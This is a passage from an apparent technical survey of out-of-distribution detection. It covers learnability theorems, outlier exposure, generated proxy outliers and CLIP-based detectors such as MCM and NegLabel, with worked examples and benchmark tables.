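Suppose a learner knows both distributions in world A, the three-input example in which most outliers are c, but not the outlier share π. Input b has probability 0.4 under p_in and 0.1 under p_out. Accepting b is right only if 0.4(1 − π) > 0.1π, that is, if π < 0.8. At π = 0.5, rejecting b adds 0.2 to the risk and accepting it adds 0.05. At π = 0.9, rejecting it adds 0.04 and accepting it adds 0.09.

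The ID samples look the same in both cases, so the learner accepts b with some probability q that cannot depend on π. Its expected risk exceeds the lowest possible risk by at least 0.15(1 − q) when π is 0.5 and 0.05q when π is 0.9. The best compromise is q = 0.75, which leaves an excess of 0.0375 in both cases, however many samples the learner has.

Fang and colleagues express the requirement that world A violates as a linear condition. For every π,

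inf R(h) = (1 − π) inf R_in(h) + π inf R_out(h),

where inf is the lowest value that rules in the class reach or approach. The equation holds only if the class contains rules that come close to the lowest false-alarm rate and the lowest OOD acceptance rate at the same time. In world A, accepting everything makes R_in zero and rejecting everything makes R_out zero, so the right-hand side is 0. At π = 0.5 the left-hand side is 0.1. Fang and colleagues prove that for a single pair of distributions with an unknown outlier share, detection is learnable exactly when this condition holds.

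The condition fails whenever p_in and p_out overlap and the class contains rules that can bring each of the two error rates to zero separately. Detection is therefore not learnable in the space of all domains for any class containing two rules that disagree about which inputs to reject.

This might suggest that an estimate of π would solve the problem. It does help if p_out is known, but not if p_out is unknown as well, as a related theorem shows. Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024), in *SCOD*, study systems that may decline to classify an input either because it is OOD or because they would probably misclassify it. The system has to accept a fixed share of ID inputs, and its objective combines its error rate on those inputs with the share of OOD inputs it accepts. The outlier share does not appear in this objective at all. The best score is still

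s(x) = r(x) + k · p_out(x) / p_in(x),

where r(x) is the classifier's expected loss at x, k is a constant that depends on the user's priorities, and high scores lead to rejection. Franc and colleagues prove that no class containing two different acceptance rules is learnable from ID samples alone.

Worlds A and B illustrate the reason. Suppose a detector has to accept 90% of ID inputs. Rejecting c is the best rule in world A, but it catches no outliers in world B. In world B, the best rule is to reject a random fifth of the a inputs, which lowers the share of accepted outliers to 82%. The training data are identical in both worlds, so no learner can choose the right rule in both.

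Fang and colleagues also define learnability for AUROC, which does not depend on π. For any one ranking, the average of its AUROCs in worlds A and B equals its AUROC against an even mixture of the two OOD distributions. The best ranking against that mixture is b, a, c, with an AUROC of 0.74. The best rankings for the separate worlds have AUROCs of 0.925 and 0.705, which average 0.815. A learner that cannot tell the worlds apart must therefore fall at least 0.075 short of the best AUROC in at least one of them. The general version of this comparison is a second linear condition, which requires the best AUROC against a mixture of OOD distributions to equal the average of the best AUROCs against each distribution, weighted as in the mixture. Fang and colleagues prove that this condition is necessary for learnability under AUROC. They also prove that learnability fails in the space of all domains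 if the class contains two rankings that put some pair of inputs in opposite orders.

### When the supports are disjoint

A domain has a perfect detector if the supports of its p_in and p_out do not overlap. Fang and colleagues prove that detection is still not learnable in the space of all such domains if the class of rules has a finite VC dimension and meets two mild conditions: each input is rejected by at least one rule in the class, and there is no limit to how many inputs a rule can accept. The space contains a domain for every division of a large set of inputs into accepted and rejected, but a class of finite VC dimension cannot produce every division, so some domains need a detector that the class does not contain.

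A richer class helps if the number of possible inputs is finite. The learner can then accept exactly the inputs it has seen. It never accepts an outlier, because the supports are disjoint. With k possible inputs, its expected false-alarm rate after n samples is at most k/(en), where e is about 2.718. Fang and colleagues prove that for fully connected neural networks, an architecture that makes detection learnable in this space exists if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels can take 2^24,576 values, so the bound is too loose to be useful at any realistic sample size.

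#### Compatibility

A more informative result concerns spaces with finitely many ID distributions. Fang and colleagues group together domains that have the same labelled ID distribution and call them ID-consistent. No amount of training data can distinguish the worlds within a group. Worlds A and B belong to the same group, and so do all the worlds in the earlier derivation that share a p_in but differ in their domain posterior.

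The compatibility condition requires that, for every group and every ε > 0, the class contain a single rule that comes within ε of the lowest R_in and the lowest R_out in every world in the group. If the inputs are bounded and the space contains finitely many ID distributions, detection is learnable exactly when this condition holds. Because there are finitely many candidates, a learner with enough samples can identify the true ID distribution, and therefore the true world's group. More samples cannot distinguish between worlds in that group, so one rule has to work for all of them.

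Worlds A and B violate the condition. But suppose that p_in covers only a and b, and that the outliers are all c in one world and all d in the other. The rule "accept a and b" is then perfect in both worlds, so the learner does not have to distinguish them.

Fang and colleagues motivate the finite list by noting that researchers only ever have finitely many ID datasets, such as CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. But each dataset is only a sample from a distribution, so a developer cannot look up the distribution's exact support, as the learner in the theorem can for every distribution on its list.

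Another of their positive results needs no list. It assumes that a perfect rule exists in a class of limited complexity, and that an even mixture of p_in and p_out has a density between 1/b and b everywhere in an input space of finite volume. The lower limit matters most because it implies that any region without ID inputs contains a substantial number of outliers, so a learner can reject regions where it finds no samples. This is close to Bishop's assumption of a constant p_out.

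### A gap too narrow to see

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, ask whether a weaker guarantee would make detection learnable in more cases. Under uniform learnability, which Fang and colleagues study, a single sample size must be enough for every domain at a given accuracy. Under non-uniform learnability, the learner can keep sampling for as long as the domain requires, but it must eventually stop and return a detector with the required accuracy.

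Garov and Chaudhuri let a detector accept any set of inputs, so a failure cannot come from a poor choice of rules. They also treat π as known, and prove that this makes no difference to learnability when every domain has a perfect detector. They leave out class labels. If the supports are disjoint, developers can train a detector and a classifier separately and combine them. If the supports overlap, the combination can do worse than rejecting every input. In Garov and Chaudhuri's example, two equally common classes and the outliers all have the same distribution, and π is 0.4. An input is ID with probability 0.6, so the best detector accepts every input. Each class has probability 0.3, so the combination is wrong 70% of the time, while rejecting everything is wrong 60% of the time.

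They prove that disjoint supports are not enough even for non-uniform learnability. A simplified version of the proof works on the interval from 0 to 1. Let p_in be uniform on the interval except for a gap of width w, and let every outlier be the same number y inside the gap. A detector that accepts everything except y makes no errors. But if w is much smaller than 1/n, a sample of n inputs looks almost exactly like a uniform sample from the whole interval, so the learner has almost no evidence of where the gap is.

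Let v be the average share of the interval that the learner accepts. Averaged over the possible positions of y, its risk is about

(1 − π)(1 − v) + πv,

which cannot be lower than the smaller of π and 1 − π. Accepting everything has a risk of π, and rejecting everything has a risk of 1 − π. In the worst case, then, a learner with any number of ID samples does no better than one that ignores them. Garov and Chaudhuri state a weaker bound, π(1 − π), which they write as α(1 − α). At π = 0.1 it is 0.09, whereas a detector that accepts everything has a risk of 0.1.

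Taking more samples does not help, because the space also includes a domain in which the interval has no gap. A non-uniform learner has to stop sampling at some point in that domain too, and some gaps are so narrow that the learner would have missed them by then.

This construction also refutes a conjecture from the 2022 conference version of Fang and colleagues' work, that compatibility is enough for learnability if the class of rules is learnable in the ordinary supervised sense. The rules "accept everything except y" have VC dimension 1, so they are learnable in that sense, and each domain has a perfect rule among them. As Garov and Chaudhuri state the conjecture, it requires a good rule for each domain separately, while the compatibility condition requires one rule for all domains with the same p_in. The conjecture fails under this stricter condition too. If the outlier is always in the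 exact middle of the gap, p_in determines its position, so only one domain has each p_in and the stricter condition holds, but a finite sample still does not reveal the gap.

#### No free lunch

In supervised learning, the No Free Lunch theorem states that no learner does well on every distribution. Garov and Chaudhuri prove a version for detection. Suppose a learner draws N samples, and the domain space lets us divide some 3N inputs into ID and OOD in any way we like. We choose 2N of them at random as ID and make the other N OOD, with equal probabilities within each group. The learner sees at most N of the ID inputs, so at least 2N inputs remain unseen, including all N OOD inputs, and the learner can't tell which of the unseen inputs are OOD. Accepting all the unseen inputs has a risk of π, and rejecting them all has a risk of at least (1 − π)/2. The learner's expected risk in some domain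 is therefore at least the smaller of these two numbers.

If the domain space contains such sets of every size, and probability can move freely within the supports, no fixed number of samples is enough, so detection is not uniformly learnable. Garov and Chaudhuri define a VC dimension for domain spaces that measures how large these sets can be. A finite VC dimension guarantees learnability in supervised learning but not in detection. The domains with a single outlier in a narrow gap have a VC dimension of 1, because none of them has two different outliers.

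### Assumptions that are strong enough

Garov and Chaudhuri get positive results by assuming disjoint supports and making further assumptions about geometry or smoothness. The constants in these assumptions, such as the width of the gap, must be known in advance.

| Assumption, in addition to disjoint supports | Non-uniformly learnable? | Uniformly learnable? |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | No |
| ID and OOD supports are more than τ apart | Yes | Only with a known limit on the diameter of the ID support |
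| p_in or p_out has a Hölder-continuous density | Yes | Only with a known limit on the diameter of the ID support |
| The ID support is convex | No, except in one dimension | No, except in one dimension |
| The ID support is convex and p_in has a density | Yes | No, except in one dimension |

Most learners in the positive results use or adapt one cautious procedure. The learner considers every domain in the space that could have produced its samples, and it accepts an input only if none of these domains has outliers there. If the true domain is in the space, this detector never accepts an OOD input, so its error depends only on how many ID inputs it rejects.

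Suppose a learner has three ID samples on a line, at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5. If the ID and OOD supports are more than τ apart, no outlier can be within τ of a sample, so the learner accepts every point that close. With τ = 0.05, it accepts three short intervals, the first two of which meet at 0.15. With τ = 0.2, the intervals merge into one. If the learner instead assumes that the ID support is convex, the support must contain every point between 0.1 and 0.5.

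| Assumption | Accepted inputs | Verdict on 0.35 | Verdict on 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap of more than 0.05 | 0.05 to 0.25 and 0.45 to 0.55 | Reject | Reject |
| Gap of more than 0.2 | −0.1 to 0.7 | Accept | Accept |
| Convex ID support | 0.1 to 0.5 | Accept | Reject |

The samples are the same in all three rows, and each detector is error-free on outliers if its assumption is true.

With a gap, the learner accepts nearly all ID inputs once it has enough data, because a new ID input is then likely to fall within τ of a training input. A uniform guarantee also requires the limit on the diameter, because an unbounded line can hold any number of points spaced 2τ apart. The space allows every division of these points into ID and OOD, so the No Free Lunch theorem applies.

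Even with a limit, the guarantee weakens quickly as the dimension grows. Garov and Chaudhuri's proof divides the region that could contain ID inputs into cubes with a diagonal of τ. The learner can accept a whole cube once it has one sample there, so it needs a sample in every cube that holds a non-negligible share of p_in. For an ID support of diameter 1 and τ = 0.05, the upper bound on the number of cubes is 40 in one dimension and about 10^21 in ten.

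#### Smooth densities

A density f is Hölder-continuous if |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ C|x − x′|^γ for some constants C and γ, so it cannot change abruptly. This smoothness rules out the narrow gap that makes every learner fail when disjoint supports are the only assumption. With C = 10 and γ = 1, a density can fall from 1 to 0 only over a distance of at least 0.1. If p_in is zero at the outlier y and reaches 1 on both sides, the ID inputs must thin out over a stretch at least 0.2 wide, and this thinning will be visible in a moderately large sample. The learner estimates p_in and accepts the regions where the estimate is high enough.

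If p_out is the smooth distribution instead, its density is zero at every ID input and rises only gradually around it. The learner accepts a small neighbourhood of each sample, and few outliers fall in that neighbourhood.

Both versions let the supports touch, so they cover some cases of near-OOD detection, which Fang and colleagues had left as an open question. The version for p_in is attractive because its constants describe only the ID distribution, and it assumes only that the outliers' support is disjoint from the ID support. But requiring a Hölder-continuous density is still demanding. The uniform distribution on the interval from 0 to 1 fails because its density jumps from 1 to 0 at the ends, and a distribution concentrated on a surface in a high-dimensional space has no density at all.

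#### Convex supports

Under convexity, the cautious learner accepts the convex hull of its samples, which is the smallest convex region that contains them. This works well in one dimension, because only ID inputs beyond the two extreme samples cause false alarms. In two dimensions, Garov and Chaudhuri construct a distribution for which it fails. The distribution spreads probability 1 − ε evenly over a circle and the remaining ε over the disc inside, so its support is the whole disc, which is convex. The hull of any finite sample is a polygon that touches the circle only at its corners, if at all. Almost every new input on the circle therefore falls outside the hull. If ε is 0.01, the detector rejects at least 99% of ID inputs, however many samples it has.

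A learner that also accepts the arcs between its samples makes errors in other domains. Removing a tiny cap from the disc leaves a convex region, and an outlier can lie where the cap was. The learner almost certainly can't tell from its samples that the cap is missing.

Requiring p_in to have a density excludes this case, because the boundary of a convex region has no area and so holds no probability. The hull then eventually covers nearly all ID inputs, but no single sample size is enough for every domain. For example, p_in can have a density on a thin ring instead of lying on the circle. With 1,000 evenly spaced samples on a circle of radius 1, the hull is a polygon, and the middle of each side is about 0.000005 from the circle. A ring much thinner than that lies almost entirely outside the polygon.

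### From the theorems to practice

Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may succeed because real data have some of these properties. They observe that distance-based detectors rely on geometric separation, which can appear in the features of a suitably trained network even if it is absent from the pixels. Fang and colleagues prove that a detector that measures the distance to the nearest training inputs approaches the lowest possible risk if a gap exists, the input space is closed and bounded, and the ID classes are learnable.

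The width of the gap depends on where the outliers are, so a developer cannot check it with ID data. A held-out ID sample shows only how many false alarms a given τ causes. Increasing τ never adds false alarms, so a developer who chose τ only to minimize them would accept everything.

The usual practice of setting a threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs avoids this extreme. For a nearest-neighbour detector, this threshold is a distance t, and the detector catches every outlier if the gap is wider than t. More ID data help because t shrinks as the training inputs become denser, so a narrower gap is enough. But with n training inputs in d dimensions, the distance to the nearest neighbour shrinks roughly as n^(−1/d). Doubling the data reduces t by half in one dimension, by 7% in ten and by 0.7% in a hundred. More data also cannot create a gap where none exists, as with the cats and dogs whose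 features almost entirely overlapped.

Developers often tune a detector's constants on a separate OOD dataset chosen ad hoc, which may not resemble the outliers the system will meet, as Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026) note in *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data*. They propose a tuning method that uses only the network's training data, and report that it consistently beats their baselines for detectors with many parameters and roughly matches them for detectors with few. Such a method can be useful, but the theorems imply that it can succeed only on outliers that fit its built-in assumption.

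#### Recent extensions

Two papers from 2026 apply similar arguments to neighbouring problems. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* considers detectors that adjust themselves using unlabelled deployment inputs. The same unlabelled data could result from drift that makes unusual ID inputs more common, or from the arrival of outliers that look just like those inputs. A detector that guarantees a low false-alarm rate under drift therefore cannot also guarantee full detection of such outliers. Separating the two cases would require labels or a further assumption.

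Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026) study prediction outside the training range, rather than detection, in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*. They trained a network on the sine function between −π and π and tested it between π and 3π. Its average relative error in the test range was 155.9% when the input was x and 0.3% when the inputs were sin x and cos x. Both versions had an error of 0.3% within the training range, so that error could not show which would extrapolate better. A degree-nine polynomial also matches the sine closely within the training range but departs from it outside.

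Aguilar and colleagues contrast their result with No Free Lunch theorems, which require an unrestricted family of possibilities and therefore no longer apply once we assume something like smoothness. Their own argument requires only two smooth candidates, so it still applies under that assumption. In detection, smoothness is enough for learnability when the supports are disjoint, but it does not help with the overlapping Gaussians discussed earlier, because outliers centred at 2 and outliers centred at −2 both have smooth densities.

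#### Worst cases and typical cases

All these theorems concern the worst domain in a space. Garov and Chaudhuri point out that this amounts to letting an adversary choose the domain after seeing the learner, whereas benchmark tests involve no such adversary. In most products, there is little reason to worry about an outlier hidden in an invisibly narrow gap. Garov and Chaudhuri expect a theory of average risk to give more positive results, and acknowledge that their own results still do not explain why detectors succeed across so many applications and benchmarks.

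The worst case matters for a safety guarantee, or where someone is trying to get an input past the detector. For other uses, an average over the possible worlds would be more informative, but it requires a probability for each world. Suppose world A has probability 0.9 and world B 0.1. Ranking inputs by p_in then has an average AUROC of 0.862, the highest any ranking can achieve, although it is worse than chance in world B. If the probabilities were reversed, the same ranking would average 0.358.

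For a fixed p_in, a ranking's average AUROC over many possible OOD distributions equals its AUROC against the average of those distributions. A developer who only cares about average performance therefore needs a reasonable guess at that average distribution, but does not need to know which distribution the outliers will come from.

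## Outliers chosen in advance: collected images, generated points and names of absent classes

A developer who has no sample of future outliers can guess what they will look like and, before deployment, collect or generate proxy outliers to stand in for them. Adding these to the training set supplies the value of the domain variable that in-distribution data lack, so an ordinary classifier can learn to predict that variable.

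Let q be the distribution of the proxies. If a classifier trains on equal numbers of ID inputs and proxies, its ideal output is

g(x) = p_in(x) / [p_in(x) + q(x)].

This is Bayes' formula for the domain posterior at π = 0.5, with q in place of p_out. It ranks inputs correctly only if p_in/q puts them in the same order as p_in/p_out does. In the three-input example, a developer with no idea what to expect might use a, b and c equally often as proxies. The classifier's outputs are then 0.6, 0.545 and 0.231, which is the right order in world A and the reverse of the right order in world B. The table compares this choice with three others:

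| Proxies | g at a | g at b | g at c | AUROC, world A | AUROC, world B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.6 | 0.545 | 0.231 | 0.925 | 0.295 |
| World A's outliers | 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.925 | 0.295 |
| World B's outliers | 0.357 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.075 | 0.705 |
| Half from each world | 0.526 | 0.8 | 0.182 | 0.875 | 0.605 |

Uniform proxies produce the same ranking as p_in itself, and Bitterwolf and colleagues prove that this holds generally. The last row supports using varied proxies. The mixture's AUROC is 0.05 lower than that of uniform proxies in world A but 0.31 higher in world B.

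g is zero over zero where neither p_in nor q puts any probability, so training does not determine the classifier's output there. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore recommend proxies that cover the whole input space. No collection of photographs does that, so in practice the output also depends on how the network extrapolates.

### Outlier exposure

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, took their proxies from large public datasets. They fine-tuned a trained classifier f with K classes to minimize

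E_in[−log f_y(x)] + λ E_q[−(1/K) Σ_k log f_k(x)].

The expectation over ID data is the ordinary cross-entropy loss. The expectation over proxies is lowest when the classifier gives each class a probability of 1/K, so the network learns to predict with low confidence on proxies. At test time, the score is still the maximum softmax probability.

For classifiers of small images, the proxies came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection scraped from the web. For larger images they came from ImageNet-22K, which has about 22,000 classes, and for text from Wikipedia. The researchers removed any proxies that also appeared in the CIFAR datasets or belonged to ImageNet's 1,000 standard classes. They set λ using separate validation outliers, without tuning it to the test outliers. Their AUROCs are averages over several OOD sets:

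| ID data | Maximum softmax probability | With outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 98.0 | 100.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 89.3 | 97.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 73.1 | 87.9 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 64.9 | 92.2 |
| Scenes (Places365) | 66.5 | 90.6 |
| Newsgroup posts | 82.7 | 97.7 |
| Film reviews | 61.6 | 89.3 |

The method also helped a density model detect images of house numbers. For a PixelCNN++ trained on CIFAR-10, fine-tuning with a loss that penalizes high likelihoods on proxies raised the AUROC against SVHN from 15.8 to 75.8.

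Detection depended heavily on the choice of proxies. When Hendrycks and colleagues used noisy copies of training images, the network quickly memorized the noise pattern and detected new outliers no better than before. Using CIFAR-10 as proxies for a CIFAR-100 classifier hardly helped either. They also varied the number of CIFAR-100 classes used as proxies for a CIFAR-10 classifier. The area under the precision–recall curve, another summary of detection performance, was 78.5% with ten classes and 85.1% with thirty, and further classes added little. Variety mattered more than size, since 50,000 of the 80 million tiny images worked almost as well as the full set.

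Proxies can also differ from ID data in ways that have nothing to do with real outliers. In the text experiments, Hendrycks and colleagues had to preprocess the Wikipedia sentences to make them more like the ID text. Otherwise the network could meet the training objective by using superficial cues, and the resulting detector was weaker.

#### What the loss estimates

We can find the ideal solution for outlier exposure by minimizing the loss separately at each input. With g(x) now defined as p_in(x) / [p_in(x) + λq(x)], the ideal class probabilities are

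f_k(x) = g(x) · p(k | d_in, x) + (1 − g(x)) / K.

Bitterwolf and colleagues prove the equivalent result in terms of the domain posterior. The weight λ acts as the odds π/(1 − π), so the value of 0.5 that Hendrycks and colleagues used for images corresponds to an outlier share of one third. If m(x) is the largest class probability given that x is ID, the detection score is

g(x) · [m(x) − 1/K] + 1/K.

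The score therefore mixes an estimate of the input's domain with certainty about its class. For example, suppose a classifier has two classes and an ID photograph is equally likely to belong to either. Then g is 1 and m is 0.5, so the score is 0.5. An input that is certainly an outlier, with g = 0, also scores 0.5.

A simpler design gives the classifier an extra class, numbered K + 1, and labels every proxy with it. The ideal probability of the extra class is 1 − g(x), and the ideal probability of a known class k is g(x) · p(k | d_in, x). That product is the joint class-domain probability, with q in place of p_out. The labels on the proxies determine both factors, whereas Hsu and colleagues tried to obtain the product from the structure of a classifier, using a training loss that could not determine them.

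With an extra class, the detector can score an input by g(x), which is one minus the probability of the extra class, or by g(x) · m(x), the largest probability among the known classes. Here m(x) is the largest known-class probability given that the input is not in the extra class. If test outliers come from q, g is the best possible score. The score g also ranks inputs in the same order as the ideal solution of the energy-based fine-tuning discussed earlier. If m were the same for every input, outlier exposure and both of these scores would rank inputs identically. Otherwise, including m can lower the rank of an ambiguous ID input, but it can also help detect an outlier that q does not cover.

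#### Near and far outliers

To compare these methods fairly, Bitterwolf and colleagues trained them in the same way. They took their proxies from OpenImages, a large collection of photographs, because the creators of 80 Million Tiny Images had withdrawn that dataset after researchers found offensive pictures in it. The table gives FPR@95, and the average covers all their test sets except OpenImages.

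| ID data and score | Average | SVHN | Tiny Images | The other CIFAR dataset | OpenImages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary classifier | 53.0 | 47.9 | 53.4 | 60.4 | 63.7 |
| CIFAR-10, outlier exposure | 15.2 | 9.6 | 42.3 | 54.1 | 3.5 |
| CIFAR-10, extra class, g | 18.8 | 2.4 | 56.4 | 72.0 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10, extra class, g · m | 16.5 | 7.5 | 44.6 | 55.2 | 1.7 |
| CIFAR-100, ordinary classifier | 67.6 | 75.5 | 77.4 | 80.6 | 80.8 |
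| CIFAR-100, outlier exposure | 35.0 | 47.4 | 77.4 | 84.6 | 1.3 |
| CIFAR-100, extra class, g | 31.1 | 11.6 | 81.3 | 93.9 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-100, extra class, g · m | 33.3 | 37.1 | 78.2 | 84.5 | 1.3 |

Proxies cut the average FPR@95 sharply, and the differences between the methods are small. But with CIFAR-100 as ID data, 93.9% of CIFAR-10 images pass as ID under the score g. That is almost as bad as a random score and much worse than the ordinary classifier trained without proxies.

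A likely reason is that both CIFAR datasets were drawn from 80 Million Tiny Images. A network that learns to separate CIFAR-100 from OpenImages can rely on differences between the two sources, such as how the pictures were cropped and shrunk. CIFAR-10 images share those properties with CIFAR-100, so the network tends to treat them as ID. This would also explain why g does no better than the ordinary classifier on Tiny Images.

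Including m limits the damage. Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend g · m as the safest choice when the developer does not know what outliers to expect. They also found that training on proxies can improve a network's features. On CIFAR-10, they trained a classifier with ordinary cross-entropy while it shared its features with a detector of proxies. Its confidence had an average FPR@95 of 29.3%, compared with 53.0% for the ordinary classifier, but on CIFAR-100 the averages were nearly equal.

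#### Effects on accuracy

Outlier exposure can make a classifier less accurate on familiar objects in an unfamiliar style. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with and without outlier exposure, using the TIN-597 image collection as proxy outliers. Outlier exposure improved detection on most of their sets of new classes, but not on MNIST's handwritten digits. Under covariate shift, such as blurred images or photographs of the same classes from other datasets, it lowered accuracy by more than 10%.

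In the ideal solution, the most probable class stays the same because every class receives the same extra (1 − g)/K, but the margin between classes shrinks when the image looks like a proxy. With ten classes and g = 0.01, a class whose probability would otherwise be 0.9 gets 0.108, while the others get about 0.099 each. A small error in the network's output can then change the predicted class.

Li and colleagues also report lower accuracy on ID images, but this drop is not inevitable. In the experiments by Bitterwolf and colleagues, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 95.1% with outlier exposure and 95.2% without it. The loss under covariate shift is harder to avoid if a product should keep working on blurred pictures but training on its proxies lowers its confidence on anything unusual.

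#### An extra class with too few examples

Li and colleagues call adding an extra class the most natural way to correct a classifier that can only choose among known classes. To test this, they trained a ResNet-18 with keyboards and porcupines as the ID classes and cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. When tested on the other classes of CIFAR-100, the network detected bottles and cans as OOD, which resemble cups, but did poorly on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

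Li and colleagues conclude that an extra class works only when the proxies closely resemble the test outliers. Their experiment used only two proxy classes, which is too few to support so strong a conclusion. Hendrycks and colleagues saw a clear gain from increasing the number of proxy classes from ten to thirty, and OpenImages proxies helped with house numbers. Still, the hamster example shows on a small scale, as CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10 did, that a detector can learn a boundary between ID data and proxies that leaves many other inputs on the ID side.

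### Generated outliers

Collecting varied outliers can be expensive, and some fields have no equivalent of a web-scale photograph collection. Several methods therefore generate substitute outliers from the ID data, each using its own rule for where outliers lie.

#### Images near the boundary

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Training Confidence-Calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples*, generate proxies with a generative adversarial network (GAN). A GAN has a generator that turns random numbers into images and a discriminator that learns to distinguish them from real ones. Normally the generator only tries to produce images that the discriminator takes for training data. Lee and colleagues add the term

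β · KL(uniform ‖ p(y | x)),

which measures how far the classifier's probabilities for a generated image are from being equal. The generator lowers this term by producing images that the classifier is unsure about, while the usual GAN loss keeps them close to the training data. The classifier trains at the same time, minimizing the same term on the generated images along with its ordinary loss. Each network's progress is meant to help the other.

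This approach assumes that the most useful proxies lie just outside the ID data. The researchers write that the effect of the boundary "might propagate to the entire out-of-distribution space". They illustrate this with two Gaussian classes in a square from −50 to 50 on each axis. With 100 proxies spread over the whole square, the classifier remained overconfident near the ID data. When the 100 proxies were confined to a square from −20 to 20, it was confident around the ID data and unsure everywhere else, including areas without proxies.

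Lee and colleagues say that this approach needs no assumption about the test outliers, but it does need one about how the network extrapolates. Results from outlier exposure suggest that this assumption does not always hold. When Hendrycks and colleagues gave more weight to proxies hard to distinguish from ID data, detection improved on the hardest outliers but became slightly worse on noise.

Another weakness of the GAN is that its extra term favours images the classifier is already unsure about. The car-and-truck classifier that took dogs for trucks was confident about them, so the term would not push the generator to produce dogs, although they are the outliers the classifier most needs to be trained on.

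Lee and colleagues used a GAN to raise the detection rate for LSUN scenes from 14.0% to 39.1%, at a false-alarm rate of 5%, with a 13-layer VGGNet trained on CIFAR-10. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, Lee's group had tuned the networks separately for each kind of test outlier. Hendrycks and colleagues reran the code with its default settings and one network for all test sets. On CIFAR-10, the GAN raised the average AUROC only from 88.1 to 89.6. Fine-tuning the same network with real images as proxy outliers raised it to 97.2.

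#### Points in feature space

Generating a few hundred or thousand features is easier than generating a convincing image. *VOS* (Du, Wang et al., 2022) fits the same Gaussians to the features as the Mahalanobis detector, draws points from them, and keeps only those whose density is below a small threshold ε. These points serve as outliers, which the network learns to separate from ID inputs using its energy score. *VOS* re-estimates the Gaussians as the network's features change.

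VOS assumes that outliers have features in the low-density outer regions of the known classes. In an idealized case with one class, fixed features and a Gaussian that fits perfectly, let δ be the share of ID inputs whose density is below ε. The proxies then have density p_in/δ in the outer region and zero elsewhere, so a balanced classifier's ideal output is 1 in the centre and δ/(1 + δ) in the outer region. This is a threshold on the Mahalanobis distance, so any improvement over the Mahalanobis detector must come from how training changes the features or how the network extrapolates.

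Du and colleagues tested VOS on object detection, in which a network finds and labels each object in a picture. They trained on everyday objects in PASCAL VOC and used objects from other classes in MS-COCO as outliers. VOS had an FPR@95 of 47.5%, compared with 56.9% for the energy score, 60.9% for GAN-generated proxies and 96.5% for the Mahalanobis distance. Training on the points made a large difference, even though the Gaussians that produced them were a very poor detector by themselves. But when outliers share the features of a known class, as the dogs did with the cats, VOS will train the network to accept them.

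#### Edited photographs

In *Synthesizing Near-Boundary OOD Samples for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2025) use large pretrained models to edit ID photographs. Given a picture of a panda, a multimodal language model lists other things in the scene, such as bamboo, leaves and a railing. A diffusion model then redraws the picture with that list as its prompt. Gradients from a ResNet-50's energy score adjust the diffusion model's starting noise, and three rounds of adjustment gradually replace the panda with background elements. In one published example, lipsticks become flowers in the same setting.

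The SynOOD method assumes that difficult outliers look like ID photographs with the main subject replaced. This is plausible for a camera that watches a fixed scene, but less so for an unfamiliar animal species that differs from a known one only in detail. SynOOD uses the edited pictures to fine-tune a detector that compares images with words.

### Names of absent classes

An image–text model such as CLIP turns images and phrases into vectors in a shared space. It trains on hundreds of millions of captioned web images, learning to place each image close to its caption. A developer can then build a classifier from a list of class names. The classifier labels a new image with the name whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to the image's vector.

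Ming and colleagues proposed a detector called MCM for such models in 2022. Let s_i(x) be the similarity between image x and the name of class i, and τ a temperature. With K known classes,

MCM(x) = max_i exp(s_i(x)/τ) / Σ_j exp(s_j(x)/τ).

This is the maximum softmax probability with similarities as logits. The detector needs no training images of the known classes, but an image that matches none of the names well can still score highly if it is slightly more similar to one name than to the others.

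NegLabel, which Jiang and colleagues introduced in 2024, adds negative labels, which are words for things outside the list of known classes. It takes them from WordNet, a large lexical database of English. With M negative labels, numbered K + 1 to K + M,

NegLabel(x) = Σ_{i ≤ K} exp(s_i(x)/τ) / Σ_{j ≤ K+M} exp(s_j(x)/τ).

The score is the total probability that the model gives to the known names. It has the same form as g in a classifier with an extra class, except that the extra class now consists of thousands of names from the word list, which are used in place of proxy images.

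For example, suppose the known classes are horse and cow, and a picture of a moose has similarities of 0.27 and 0.23 to the two names. With τ = 0.01, MCM gives it 0.98, which looks safely ID. If the negative labels include "moose" with a similarity of 0.30, the NegLabel score is 0.05. If the only negative label is "teapot" with a similarity of 0.15, the score is above 0.99. (These similarities are invented.)

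Li, Jiang and colleagues compared these detectors in 2025, with ImageNet's 1,000 classes as the known ones. They used networks of the same architecture and report FPR@95:

| Detector | iNaturalist | Scenes (SUN) | Scenes (Places) | Textures | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet classifier, maximum softmax probability | 58.4 | 73.7 | 74.4 | 71.9 | 69.6 |
| ImageNet classifier, energy | 26.1 | 36.0 | 39.9 | 57.6 | 39.9 |
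| ImageNet classifier, VOS | 29.0 | 36.9 | 38.4 | 61.0 | 41.3 |
| CLIP, MCM | 32.2 | 38.8 | 46.2 | 58.5 | 43.9 |
| CLIP, NegLabel | 1.9 | 20.5 | 35.6 | 43.6 | 25.4 |
| CLIP, SynOOD | 1.6 | 20.5 | 12.1 | 22.9 | 14.3 |

CLIP alone did not give MCM an advantage over the energy score of an ordinary classifier. The large improvement came with the negative labels, especially on iNaturalist, probably because WordNet has names for many plants and animals. Textures are harder to cover with a list of nouns. VOS, which did well on object detection, was slightly worse here than the plain energy score.

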